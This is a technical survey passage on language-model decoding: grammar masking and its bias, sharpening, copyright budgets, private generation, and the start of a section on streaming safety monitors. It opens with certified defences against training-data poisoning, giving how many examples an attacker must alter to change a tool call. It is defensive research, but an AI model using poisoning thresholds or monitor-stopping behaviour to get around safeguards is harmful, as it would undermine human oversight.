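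Short outputs with few alternatives are much easier to protect. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small model to choose among 150 tools, each on 100 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system call a different valid tool, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes. But the system chose the right tool only 67% of the time. For the other 33%, the certificate guarantees only that poisoning can't easily change the output to another valid call. It also covers only this last stage of training, since all 500 copies start from the same pretrained model. Running the copies one after another on a single chip took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

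### Robots that copy an expert

A robot lacks the protection of choosing among separate tokens, because its actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint. Its copy of an expert's action is therefore nearly always slightly off, and the error carries over into its next position. When the choices are discrete, an imitator's total error grows at most polynomially with T. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that it can grow exponentially with continuous actions.

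This happens even in stable systems. Here, the effect of any push fades exponentially, whether the expert or nobody is controlling the system. Yet for some such systems, the imitator's error in use after T steps is about 1.05^T times its error on the expert's demonstrations, up to a constant factor and a cap. 1.05^T is about 131 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result holds for every method that learns from demonstrations alone and produces a smooth rule mapping the current position to an action. Adding the same kind of random noise everywhere doesn't help.

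The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one version, the position has two coordinates, x and y, and the goal is to keep both at zero. Without control, they change like this at each step:

| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5x + 0.75y | −0.75x |
| System B | −0.875x + 0.75y | 0 |

In these demonstrations x is always zero. The expert adds −0.75y to the next x, which cancels the effect of y, and both coordinates go to zero. An imitator can learn this perfectly without learning which system it is controlling.

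A small error can make x nonzero. Left alone, system A would correct it, because a positive x makes the next y negative, and y then pulls x back. But an imitator that copies the expert cancels that pull. The expert has a separate correction for x, which the demonstrations never show. If the imitator guesses and adds a·x, each step multiplies the error by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. These factors always differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of at least 1.1875. In that system, an error of 0.001 grows past 1 within 41 steps. The expert knows which system it is in, so it removes the error in one step by using a = −1.5 in system A or a = 0.875 in system B.

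In the full construction, the first error comes from runs that start in a different region, where the expert's action follows a curve that no learner can fit exactly from a limited number of examples. In simulations of such a system, the imitator's error when deployed rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than any trained imitator because they preserved the system's own stability.

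Several common techniques in robotics avoid the assumptions behind this result. With action chunking, the robot commits to a sequence of actions, such as the next eight, before checking its position again. It can't react wrongly to an error within a chunk, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the error. In the simulations, chunking stopped the exponential growth. Diffusion policies, which draw actions from a learned distribution that can have several peaks, also did better than ordinary imitation. But chunking requires a system that is stable without control. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth, whatever kind of policy it produces.

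Even then, ordinary imitation works if the expert's positions in the demonstrations are spread out enough in every direction, and the bound on the error grows only in proportion to T. Adding small random pushes while the expert is in control can produce such demonstrations. In the example, a push would make x nonzero, and the demonstrations would show how the expert corrects it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and this kind of data collection as responses to the impossibility result. Like DAgger, exploratory data shows the learner how to recover from mistakes, but the expert can demonstrate this before the learner makes any.

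## Forcing output to follow a grammar

Software that reads a language model's output often needs it in an exact format, such as SQL or JSON, and one misplaced bracket can make the whole output unusable. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking tokens that would break the format during generation. It guarantees that every finished output is valid, but it also changes how often the model writes each valid output.

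### Blocking tokens that lead nowhere

A grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings are legal. As the model writes, a parser tracks which tokens the grammar allows next. At each step, the model computes its next-token distribution, and the decoder sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a legal string to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. This is called masking. If a model gives 50% to a closing bracket, 30% to a comma and 20% to an illegal word, masking changes these to 62.5%, 37.5% and zero. The decoder then samples a token, and the parser updates its position in the grammar. The decoder allows the end marker only when the text so far is a legal string.

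Forcing output to follow a grammar requires checking that each new token leaves at least one legal completion, not just that the text so far breaks no rule. Suppose the legal outputs are balanced brackets, at most six characters long. After three opening brackets, a fourth doesn't break any matching rule, but the two remaining characters can't close four brackets. If a legal completion always exists, generation can't get stuck, provided the vocabulary has a token for each individual character.

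Grammars are usually written in terms of symbols such as names, numbers and keywords, but a model's token can end in the middle of a symbol or span several. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) give an example in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*. The symbol B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, the symbol C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and a legal text alternates between them, starting with B. The token "aba" completes a B and begins another symbol. The decoder has to allow this token because the new symbol can still become a C, but it then has to block "b", which would produce a second B in a row.

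Earlier tools either took more than a second per token to check which tokens the grammar allowed or needed over half an hour to prepare for a new grammar. Park and colleagues' tool prepares about 18 times faster than a comparable one and takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. They also found bugs in existing tools. Some of these tools blocked legal tokens or never finished preparing for simple grammars.

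### Legal, but perhaps unfinished or wrong

By induction, the text so far can always be completed to a legal string, because this is true at the start and every permitted token keeps it true. The end marker is permitted only when the text is already legal, so every output that ends with the marker is legal, regardless of its length or the quality of the model. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove this in *Attention Meets Reachability*.

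The proof doesn't establish that the output will end. A model can keep adding items to a list until it hits the length limit, which leaves an incomplete record. A stricter mask can prevent this by allowing a token only if a legal completion would still fit into the remaining tokens, as in the six-character example.

A legal format also doesn't make the content correct. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model write SQL queries under a grammar that accepted any name as a column. In one test, all 90 queries referred to a column that didn't exist. They address this by updating the grammar during generation so that it accepts only names that exist at that point, including ones the model has just declared. This rules out nonexistent columns by the same induction, but the model can still choose a column that exists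 but is the wrong one.

### One string gets half the probability

Masking also distorts the distribution of outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small example adapted from earlier work. A model writes five bits and gives all 32 strings the same probability. The grammar allows 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1.

Suppose a model generates five bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Either first bit can lead to a legal string, so the mask blocks neither, and the model starts with 0 half the time. After a first 0, the mask allows only zeros. Masking therefore produces 00000 with probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 legal strings with probability 1/32. Restricting the model's own distribution to legal strings would give each one probability 1/17,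 so masking makes 00000 more than eight times as likely as it should be.

The distortion arises because masking ignores how likely each first bit is to lead to a legal string. Without the mask, a model that starts with 0 has only a 1/16 chance of producing a legal string, while one that starts with 1 is certain to. With the mask, both always produce a legal string, because the mask forces the unlikely continuation after a 0.

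The gap grows with string length. With 20 bits and the same rule, masking still produces the all-zero string half the time, although it is only one of 524,289 legal strings.

### Weighting tokens by the chance of a legal ending

The distortion has an exact correction. Let V(prefix) be the probability that the model, continuing from that prefix without a mask, ends with a legal string. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token y, given that the whole output turns out legal, is

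p(y | prefix, legal) = p(y | prefix) · V(prefix + y) / V(prefix)

The decoder should therefore multiply each token's probability by the chance of a legal ending after it, then rescale. In the example, the weights are 1/2 · 1/16 for a 0 and 1/2 · 1 for a 1, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17, as required.

This local rule gives the right distribution over whole outputs because the factors cancel. Multiplying the formula over all steps, each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next denominator. Only the last numerator, which is 1 for a finished legal string, and the first denominator remain:

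p(x | legal) = p(x) / V(start)

This is the model's own probability for the output x, divided by the total probability of all legal outputs.

Alpay and Senturk show that masking gives the correct distribution at a step if and only if every allowed token has the same chance of a legal ending. They also show that if the largest chance is Γ times the smallest, the KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the correct one is at most ln Γ. Hoeffding's lemma tightens this bound to (ln Γ)²/8. For the first bit in the example, Γ is 16, so the bounds are 2.77 and 0.96 nats, and the true divergence is 0.75 nats.

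These divergences add up over an output. If the chances never differ by more than 1%, the tighter bound gives a total of 0.012 nats over 1,000 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation distance of at most 0.08. If they can differ by a factor of two at every step, the total could be as high as 60 nats, which is too large to give a useful bound on the distance.

### Why the correction is expensive

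Computing V exactly means adding up the probabilities of all legal continuations, and their number usually grows exponentially with length. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is hard even for the simplest model, one that picks every character uniformly at random. For this model, V(start) is the fraction of strings of a given length that are legal, so computing V would also give the number of legal strings. Counting them is #P-complete for general grammars with nested structure, so a fast exact method is very unlikely.

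Some cases are still manageable. If a format allows only a few thousand strings, a program can list them all, and it can work backwards from the end for brackets with limited depth and length.

The error in an estimate of V has to be small relative to V itself. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the truth, and the average V over the allowed tokens is V̄, the total variation distance at that step is at most δ/(V̄ − δ). A δ of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.11 when V̄ is 0.1, but a useless bound of 1 when V̄ is 0.02.

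Several estimates were tested with a toy model that writes balanced brackets. Masking alone produced a distribution at a total variation distance of 0.418 from the correct one. Looking one token ahead reduced this to 0.359 with almost no extra computation, but it did worse than masking alone on three JSON formats. Completing the text eight times from each candidate token reduced the distance to 0.018, but required about 86 extra model runs per token written.

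### Speculative decoding keeps the distortion

Serving systems often combine masking with speculative decoding, which preserves the target model's distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that if masking alone doesn't preserve the model's own distribution over legal outputs, the combination can't either. Their result covers every speculative decoder that uses the grammar only through the set of allowed tokens, applies the standard acceptance rule to the masked distributions, and restores the parser correctly after a rejection. The proof is short because speculative decoding preserves its target distribution, which here is the masked distribution. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples were within a total variation distance of 0.007 of the masked distribution.

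The distance between the masked and the correct distribution can be large. With Qwen3-8B, it was between 0.17 and 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 legal strings, and 0.996 for balanced brackets. Replacing the masked target with one weighted by the exact V corrects the distribution. On small JSON formats, speculative decoding with this target came within 0.0052 of the correct distribution.

The figure of 0.996 needs context because Qwen3-8B had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a legal bracket string without a mask. The "correct" distribution therefore describes what the model does in extremely rare cases, and matching it may not be very useful. In the toy model, strings from this distribution were also very short, averaging 2.8 characters compared with 5.9 under masking, probably because each additional bracket gives the model another chance to break a rule.

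### Cheaper ways to get close

The simplest way to get exactly the correct distribution is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, discards illegal outputs and tries again. The average number of attempts per legal output is 1/V(start), or about two in the five-bit example. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the database SQLite, and only 2 of 500 were legal. At that rate, 100 legal scripts would take about 25,000 attempts.

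An adaptive method called ASAp learns V from its own outputs. It starts by assuming that every allowed token leads to a legal ending, which is plain masking, and lowers its estimates as it encounters dead ends. In the five-bit example, a single visit to 00000 is enough to correct the estimate of V after an initial 0. At each of the last four positions, half the probability goes to an illegal token, so ASAp lowers that estimate from 1 to 1/16, the true value.

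Real grammars have far more branches. Until ASAp has explored most of them, it lowers the values of those it has visited and leaves the others at 1, which can skew the distribution. It converges in the limit, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that this can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite task, its first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than those from masking.

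Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves an output by repeated random changes. It starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point and writes a new ending, again with masking. It then accepts the new version y in place of the old version x with probability

min(1, p(y) · q(x | y) / (p(x) · q(y | x)))

Here p is the model's own probability, and q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current version is x. V(start) would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and nobody has to compute it. Every version is legal. The distance from the correct distribution never increases, and it shrinks to zero as long as the method sometimes rewrites the output from the beginning.

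In the five-bit example, a chain that always starts over accepts every proposed move from 00000 to a string that begins with 1, but only one in 16 proposed moves in the other direction. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 16% after two and 6.9% after five. After ten steps it is 5.9%, which equals 1/17 to that precision.

In tests on grammars for logical formulas, ten steps of the chain reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2 to 5 compared with masking, and starting over worked best. Each step requires generating another full or partial output. Ten steps aren't enough if masking rarely produces the outputs that hold most of the correct probability. When the distance between the masked and correct distributions is 0.996, some set of outputs has at least 99.6% of the correct probability but at most 0.4% of the masked probability. A chain that always starts over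 would need at least 250 steps on average to enter this set from outside.

### Helper models and parser states

Another approach computes V exactly, but for a simpler model trained to imitate the language model. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model, which summarizes everything written so far in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The decoder multiplies the language model's token probabilities by the simpler model's V. Earlier versions handled only constraints that can be checked with a fixed amount of memory, so they could not handle unlimited nesting.

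For nested formats, a parser keeps a stack of the structures it still has to close. With two kinds of bracket and a depth of 20, there are about a million possible stacks, so a table with one entry per stack is impractical. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) avoid this by using the fact that the parser must clear the top item before it can reach the rest. They use a helper model to compute the probability of clearing each item in a given number of tokens, then combine these probabilities for any stack. The computation time grows polynomially with length. The method covers the grammars of most programming languages and data formats, and it ensures that the output ends on time by requiring an empty stack after a set number of tokens. The probabilities are exact for the helper model, but the language model may behave differently.

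SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues introduced in August 2026, adjusts token probabilities using the parser's state. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask, and record the parser's state at every token and whether the finished output was legal. A small statistical model learns from these records to estimate how likely an output is to end up legal, given the parser's state, the partly written symbol and the candidate token. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. Every finished output is still legal, but no one has proved a bound on how far the output distribution is from the correct one.

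The table shows averages over 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The divergence is measured on the legal outputs among 1,000 unmasked samples.

| Method | KL divergence from the correct distribution, in nats | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.6 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.6 |
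| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.5 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.5 |

SHIM's logistic version is faster than masking, probably because it avoids long forced endings. However, it did worse than masking on one of four SQL queries, and SHIM's neural network did worse on 3 of the 14 grammars. ASAp might have improved with more samples, but on the full SQL grammar it took about 84 minutes to produce one.

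### Whether formats make answers worse

Masking can force a model into text that it would hardly ever write, although the distorted distribution doesn't necessarily make its answers worse. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the legal outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time and follows it with "a" only 1% of the time. The mask allows only "a" after "b", so 40% of the outputs are "ba". Without the mask, "ba" makes up 6% of the model's legal outputs.

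Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found evidence that this matters in practice. They used generated files as starting points for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from files generated with masking, compared with 33.7% for files from their best sampler. For a program that reads XML, the figures were 10.7% and 12.8%. Closeness to the correct distribution can't fully explain the difference, since among their three samplers the ones closest to it reached slightly fewer branches. The experiment also measures how useful a varied collection of files is, not how accurate a single answer is.

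There is also evidence that constraints help. Scribner and colleagues asked four open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, for a short string with two kinds of properly nested brackets. All four consistently failed with square and angle brackets. A program can't use an answer it can't read, so masking can raise accuracy just by making more answers readable. More specific constraints can raise it further. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, masks built from valid names raised the share of SQL queries with the right result from 76% to 100%.

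These results don't settle whether requiring a format makes a model reason worse. A format might do so if it puts the answer before the explanation. As in the earlier example of a number followed by its prime factors, the order can make an easy task hard, and reweighting tokens doesn't change the order. Letting the model reason freely first and masking only the final answer avoids this problem.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

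The same gap between tokens and whole outputs appears with temperature, a setting in nearly every language model that controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At temperature τ, the decoder raises each token's probability to the power α = 1/τ and rescales. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, it squares the token probabilities before rescaling. This generally doesn't square the probabilities of whole answers, even allowing for rescaling.

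*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that it doesn't, using an example with two-token answers. The table gives the answers' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and the effect of squaring at each level.

| Answer | Original model | Each token sharpened | Whole answer sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 39% | 56% |
| ba | 28% | 30% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 30% | 22% |

The most probable answer is "ab", but "b" is the more probable first token because two answers begin with it. Sharpening each token's distribution therefore makes "ab" less likely. Greedy decoding, the limit of low temperature, would never produce "ab".

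The correct weight for a token again depends on what can follow it:

weight of y = p(y | prefix)^α · Σ p(z | prefix + y)^α, summed over all continuations z

The sum plays the same role as V. It is 1 after "a", which has a single continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "b". Token temperature leaves this factor out, just as masking leaves out V.

Karan and Du approximate whole-answer sharpening with α = 4 by Markov chain Monte Carlo, repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point onwards. They compared this method with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a programming test.

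| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low token temperature | Whole-answer sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Low token temperature accounts for most of the gain over ordinary sampling. On the first row, it adds 19.4 points, and whole-answer sharpening adds another 5.8. Sharpening's lead of nearly 60 points over reinforcement learning on the last row is misleading, because that training made the model worse at programming. For answers of 679 tokens, sharpening generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This factor grows in proportion to length, so at 10,000 tokens it would be about 130.

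### Doubts about the sharpened target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Candidate passages differ so much in probability that the acceptance rule nearly always keeps the more probable one. The method therefore acts as a search for probable answers, and simpler searches do about as well. With a Qwen base model on MATH500, a faster sampler called Power-SMC solved 70.6% of the problems, while a search that runs several answers in parallel and periodically copies the most probable ones solved 70.0%. On hard science questions, the copying search did worse than Power-SMC, but picking the finished answer with the highest average log-probability per token did slightly better. The accuracy comparison didn't include Karan and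 Du's original sampler.

To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. After this training, an instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low token temperature, and 41.0% on the science questions, up from 35.1%. Phi-3.5-mini scored lower on MATH500 after training than it did with Power-SMC, and the Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers.

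The collapse follows from the target because every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, making an answer 20 tokens longer makes it about 8 times less probable. At α = 4, the factor is about 4,600. The imperfect samplers avoid the collapse because they never get close to the target.

Whole-answer sharpening can also worsen the results of majority voting. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared votes among eight ordinary answers with votes among eight sharpened ones. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points.

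A correct answer often wins a vote among samples because several lines of reasoning lead to it. Suppose three lines of reasoning, each with a probability of 10%, lead to the correct answer, and one with a probability of 13.5% leads to a wrong answer. The remaining probability is spread over many improbable lines that lead to various other answers, so the correct answer leads by 30% to 13.5%. Raising each line's probability to the fourth power and renormalizing nearly eliminates the improbable lines, leaving the correct answer with 47% and the wrong one with 53%. A single sample is now more likely to be correct than before, but a vote is more likely to go to the wrong answer.

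Yang and colleagues also found that the same α barely changes the distribution on some problems and nearly collapses it on others, because the candidate answers' probabilities are more spread out there. They instead weight each candidate by its rank among the answers to the same problem, and limit the extra weight given to the top-ranked ones. With the same number of samples, this method reversed the losses and beat ordinary voting across their reasoning tests.

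## A copyright limit charged per token

No grammar can define every output that copies a novel too closely, and a filter blocks only the passages on its list. A more general approach limits how much a model's output distribution can differ from that of a model that never saw the protected work.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the book

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines a copyright limit called near access-freeness. It compares the served model with a safe model trained without the protected work. For every prompt, the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole outputs must be at most K, called the budget.

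The definition follows the legal test in the United States and many other countries, where a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. The law allows accidental similarity, so the definition does not treat anything the safe model writes by chance as infringement.

How much protection a budget gives depends on the type of divergence. The worst-case version takes the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any output, and K limits its logarithm. For any event E, such as "the output contains this passage",

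P(E under the served model) ≤ e^K · P(E under the safe model)

with K in nats. (Vyas and colleagues use bits, so their factor is 2^K.) If the safe model writes a passage with probability e^−100 and K is 50, the served model writes it with probability at most e^−50, or about 2 in 10²².

With KL divergence, K limits only the average of this logarithm, which is a much weaker guarantee. A model that recites the passage half the time, and otherwise behaves like the safe model, has a KL divergence of about 49 nats, which is within the same limit of 50. Vyas and colleagues derive a bound from KL divergence that is nearly as strong as the worst-case one, but only if the log ratio is close to its average for almost all outputs, which is not true of the reciting model.

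They also show how to build a protected model without retraining once for every book. They split the training data in half, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If each model outputs a different memorized text half the time, and the two otherwise agree, the combined model outputs neither text. But rescaling requires a sum over all possible outputs, which is impractical for text. A more practical version draws a complete answer from a model and rejects it if its probability under that model is too high compared with its probability under a safe model.

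### Mixing two models token by token

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce the limit during generation. Their method, introduced in February 2026, runs a safe model alongside a stronger one that may have memorized protected books. At each step it samples from a mixture:

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^(1−θ) · p_strong(token)^θ

The method chooses the largest θ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture's KL divergence from the safe model within the allowance for that step. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the safe model gives one a probability of 1% while the stronger model gives it 99%. With an allowance of 1 nat, the mixture can give that token a probability of about 36%, and with 3 nats, about 77%. Copying the stronger model would require an allowance of 4.5 nats.

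A limit of k per token gives an answer of up to T tokens a total limit of K = kT, because KL divergence adds up over tokens when prefixes are drawn from the mixture. These are the prefixes the decoder reaches, and it enforces the per-token limit at each one.

A fixed allowance for each token would waste budget wherever the two models agree, so the decoder carries unused budget forward. After t tokens, it has used at most kt in total. Copying tends to begin early in an answer, so the decoder starts in debt if the stronger model assigns much higher probability to parts of the prompt than the safe model does. A prompt containing the opening of a famous novel would produce a large debt.

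He et al. trained a safe 1.8-billion-parameter model on openly licensed text and paired it with Llama 3.1 70B. They tested copying on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of overlap. They combined these measures into a scale on which 0% means as much copying as Llama 3.1 70B and 100% means as little as the safe model.

The table shows the best quality each method achieved while reducing copying by at least 75%. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that a search supported, and fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

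| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse, which balances two models | 20% | 3.2 |
| TokenSwap, which takes common words from the small model | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

He and colleagues describe this quality as close to the stronger model's. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the stronger model alone. The limit can also suppress rare facts, because the decoder can't distinguish a fact that only the stronger model has learned from a memorized sentence.

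### When the budget covers the whole passage

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares such budgets with the surprisal of the passages they are meant to protect. A passage's surprisal S is the negative logarithm of its probability under the safe model. A model that always recites the passage has a divergence of exactly S from the safe model, whether measured on average or in the worst case. A budget therefore permits constant recitation if and only if it is at least S.

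Given the true text before it, the median 50-token passage from the novels has a surprisal of 159.8 nats, or about 3.2 nats per token. At He and colleagues' setting of k = 3 and T = 200, the budget is 600 nats, nearly four times what the decoder would use by reciting the passage every time. At k = 0.5 the budget is 100 nats, and the decoder could still produce the passage up to 63% of the time. If the 100 nats were a worst-case limit instead, it could do so only about once in 10²⁶ answers. He and colleagues also built a worst-case version, but they prefer the average one because infringement depends on substantial similarity, not on a single high-probability token.

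The next table shows how the threshold depends on the length of the passage, for answers of up to 200 tokens.

| Protected text | Surprisal, in nats | Budget gives no protection from | Highest possible chance of copying at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 32.0 | k = 0.16 | 100% |
| 20 tokens | 63.9 | k = 0.32 | 100% |
| 50 tokens | 159.8 | k = 0.80 | 63% |
| 64 tokens | 204.8 | k = 1.02 | 49% |
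| 100 tokens | 319.7 | k = 1.60 | 31% |

Longer answers weaken the protection for a passage, because the budget grows with the answer while the passage stays the same length. In a 2,000-token answer, a 50-token passage would lose all protection at k = 0.08.

The 600-nat budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 passages of 64 tokens that Vijayavallabh tested. The decoder's running total gives slightly more protection than this suggests. At k = 3, the decoder can have used at most 150 nats after 50 tokens, so it can open an answer with the typical 50-token passage at most 94% of the time. That limit disappears if an equally improbable passage starts a few tokens later.

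Yet little copying happened when k was low. Vijayavallabh paired nine safe models with models trained to memorize the passages. Copying began only when k reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the passages' surprisal per token, or roughly 3 nats for the novels. The running total probably explains this. Copying uses about 3.2 nats per token, so the decoder can't sustain it with a smaller allowance per token unless it has some left over from earlier tokens. Still, two more detailed predictions of where copying would begin failed. The low copying rate is therefore a measurement on particular models and books, and the published budget doesn't guarantee it for others.

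Lowering k enough to make the budget meaningful limits how much the output can benefit from the stronger model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the stronger model, imitating it on ordinary prompts used about 0.86 nats per token, but the budget protects a 50-token passage only when k is below 0.8. At k = 0.5, a language model judge rated the answers no better than the safe model's in the main comparison, though it rated them better with a lower temperature and a repetition penalty.

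### Choosing among complete drafts

Vijayavallabh's alternative is to let the safe model write n complete answers and serve one of them. Any rule can make the choice, including a score from another model. To be served, a text has to be among the drafts, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the safe model:

P(text served) ≤ n · P(text under the safe model)

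The worst-case divergence is therefore at most ln n. For 64 drafts this bound is 4.16 nats, and the typical 50-token passage has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁶⁷ of being generated. The bound doesn't depend on the answer's length, because the safe model writes every token and only the single choice between drafts adds divergence. If the system instead picks among 64 continuations every 10 tokens, the bound grows with length again, reaching 83 nats after the 20 choices in a 200-token answer.

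Anchored Decoding can't get the same benefit by dividing a small budget better across tokens. With a total budget of 4.16 nats, on average at most four tokens can have distributions that diverge from the safe model's by more than 1 nat. Selection is subject to this limit too, but it compares finished drafts, while a token-by-token mixture uses only the next-token distributions. Masking tokens to fit a grammar has a similar weakness.

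In the main comparison, the judge preferred the best of 64 drafts both to a single draft from the safe model and to Anchored Decoding's answers at k = 0.5. With the lower temperature and repetition penalty, best-of-64 and Anchored Decoding improved on the safe model by about the same amount. At high values of k, where the budget provides no protection, the winner depended on how the stronger model was prompted and sampled.

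On a server running only the safe model, generating 64 drafts for selection took 21.8 times as much computation as one answer from Anchored Decoding. When both methods used the same amount of computation, selection performed worse. Selection also can't provide knowledge that the safe model lacks. It answered 19% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 62% for Anchored Decoding at k = 20, a setting at which the decoder just uses the stronger model.

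The guarantee also depends on the safe model not having been trained on the protected passages. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on those passages, choosing among 64 drafts increased their copying by up to seven times.

### Privacy budgets for generated text

Differential privacy uses similar accounting to protect private data. It requires the distribution of outputs to stay nearly the same whether or not the data includes any one private document. This requirement has to be much stricter than a copyright limit because a few bits can reveal a diagnosis but are rarely enough to reproduce a protected passage.

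*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates text from private documents such as medical notes. At each step, the model computes its token scores once without any private document (the public scores) and once with each of B documents. The method subtracts the public scores from each document's scores, limits each difference to between −C and C, and averages the differences across documents. It adds this average to the public scores and samples the next token from the result. Replacing one document with an empty text can therefore change any score by at most C/B.

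At a sampling temperature of τ, the KL divergence between the two cases is at most

T · C² / (2B²τ²)

for an answer of up to T tokens. With C = 1, τ = 1 and 100 documents, a 500-token text has a total of at most 0.025 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality a total variation distance of at most 0.11. With 10 documents the divergence bound would be 2.5 nats. The privacy loss still grows with every token, but averaging makes each contribution very small, and fixing the maximum length in advance makes the total known before generation starts.

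Limiting only the differences makes this practical. Most of a model's scores reflect grammar and general knowledge, which it has without seeing the private documents. Vinod and colleagues found that a limit of about 1 on the differences changed few scores, while the full scores needed a limit of about 8. The smaller limit gives the same privacy with about an eighth as many documents, and so about an eighth of the computation.

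An earlier method uses public predictions whenever they are close enough to the private ones, and counts mainly the remaining tokens against the privacy budget. Their number isn't known in advance, which makes the budget harder to set. *SynBench* (2025) considers this whole approach impractical for producing large synthetic datasets, because the privacy loss grows with each token that draws on private data.

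### Whether divergence measures copying

Courts don't judge infringement by the divergence between two probability distributions, and He et al. state that their guarantee is not a legal certification of non-infringement. Divergence also treats rare facts and rare phrasing alike, although copyright protects only the phrasing.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying, which is a more serious problem. The definition limits each prompt separately, so it gives no guarantee across many prompts. Even a single prompt can defeat it by drawing on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. At least for selection among drafts, the budgets for separate answers add up. With 64 drafts per answer, the total budget for 38 answers is below the surprisal of the typical 50-token passage.

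Vyas and colleagues reply that the law allows coincidences, so it is relevant to show that a model without access to the copyrighted work would have produced much the same thing. They consider this stronger than showing that an output isn't substantially similar, but leave open whether courts will accept it. The worst-case bound also holds for any event E, so E can be "a court would find this output substantially similar", which includes paraphrases.

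It is hard to find out how often the safe model produces such outputs. Anyone with access to the model can compute the probability of an exact passage, but they have to estimate the probability of a broader event by sampling. If 19,200 sampled drafts contain no match, the safe model's match rate is below 3 in 19,200 with 95% confidence, for that prompt and that definition of a match. Choosing among 64 drafts then produces a match less than 1% of the time. But the same sample shows only that the event's surprisal is at least about 9 nats, so it can't establish that a budget of 100 nats gives any protection.

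## Monitors that read an answer as it is written

A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores the text after each new token and can stop the answer partway. A copyright budget, by contrast, limits how probable a bad passage is without checking the answer produced. A provider that checks only finished answers has to either make users wait or withdraw text they have already seen.

A good monitor stops harmful answers and leaves harmless ones alone. But a monitor that is almost always right about each token can still stop many harmless answers.

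### Where the token labels come from

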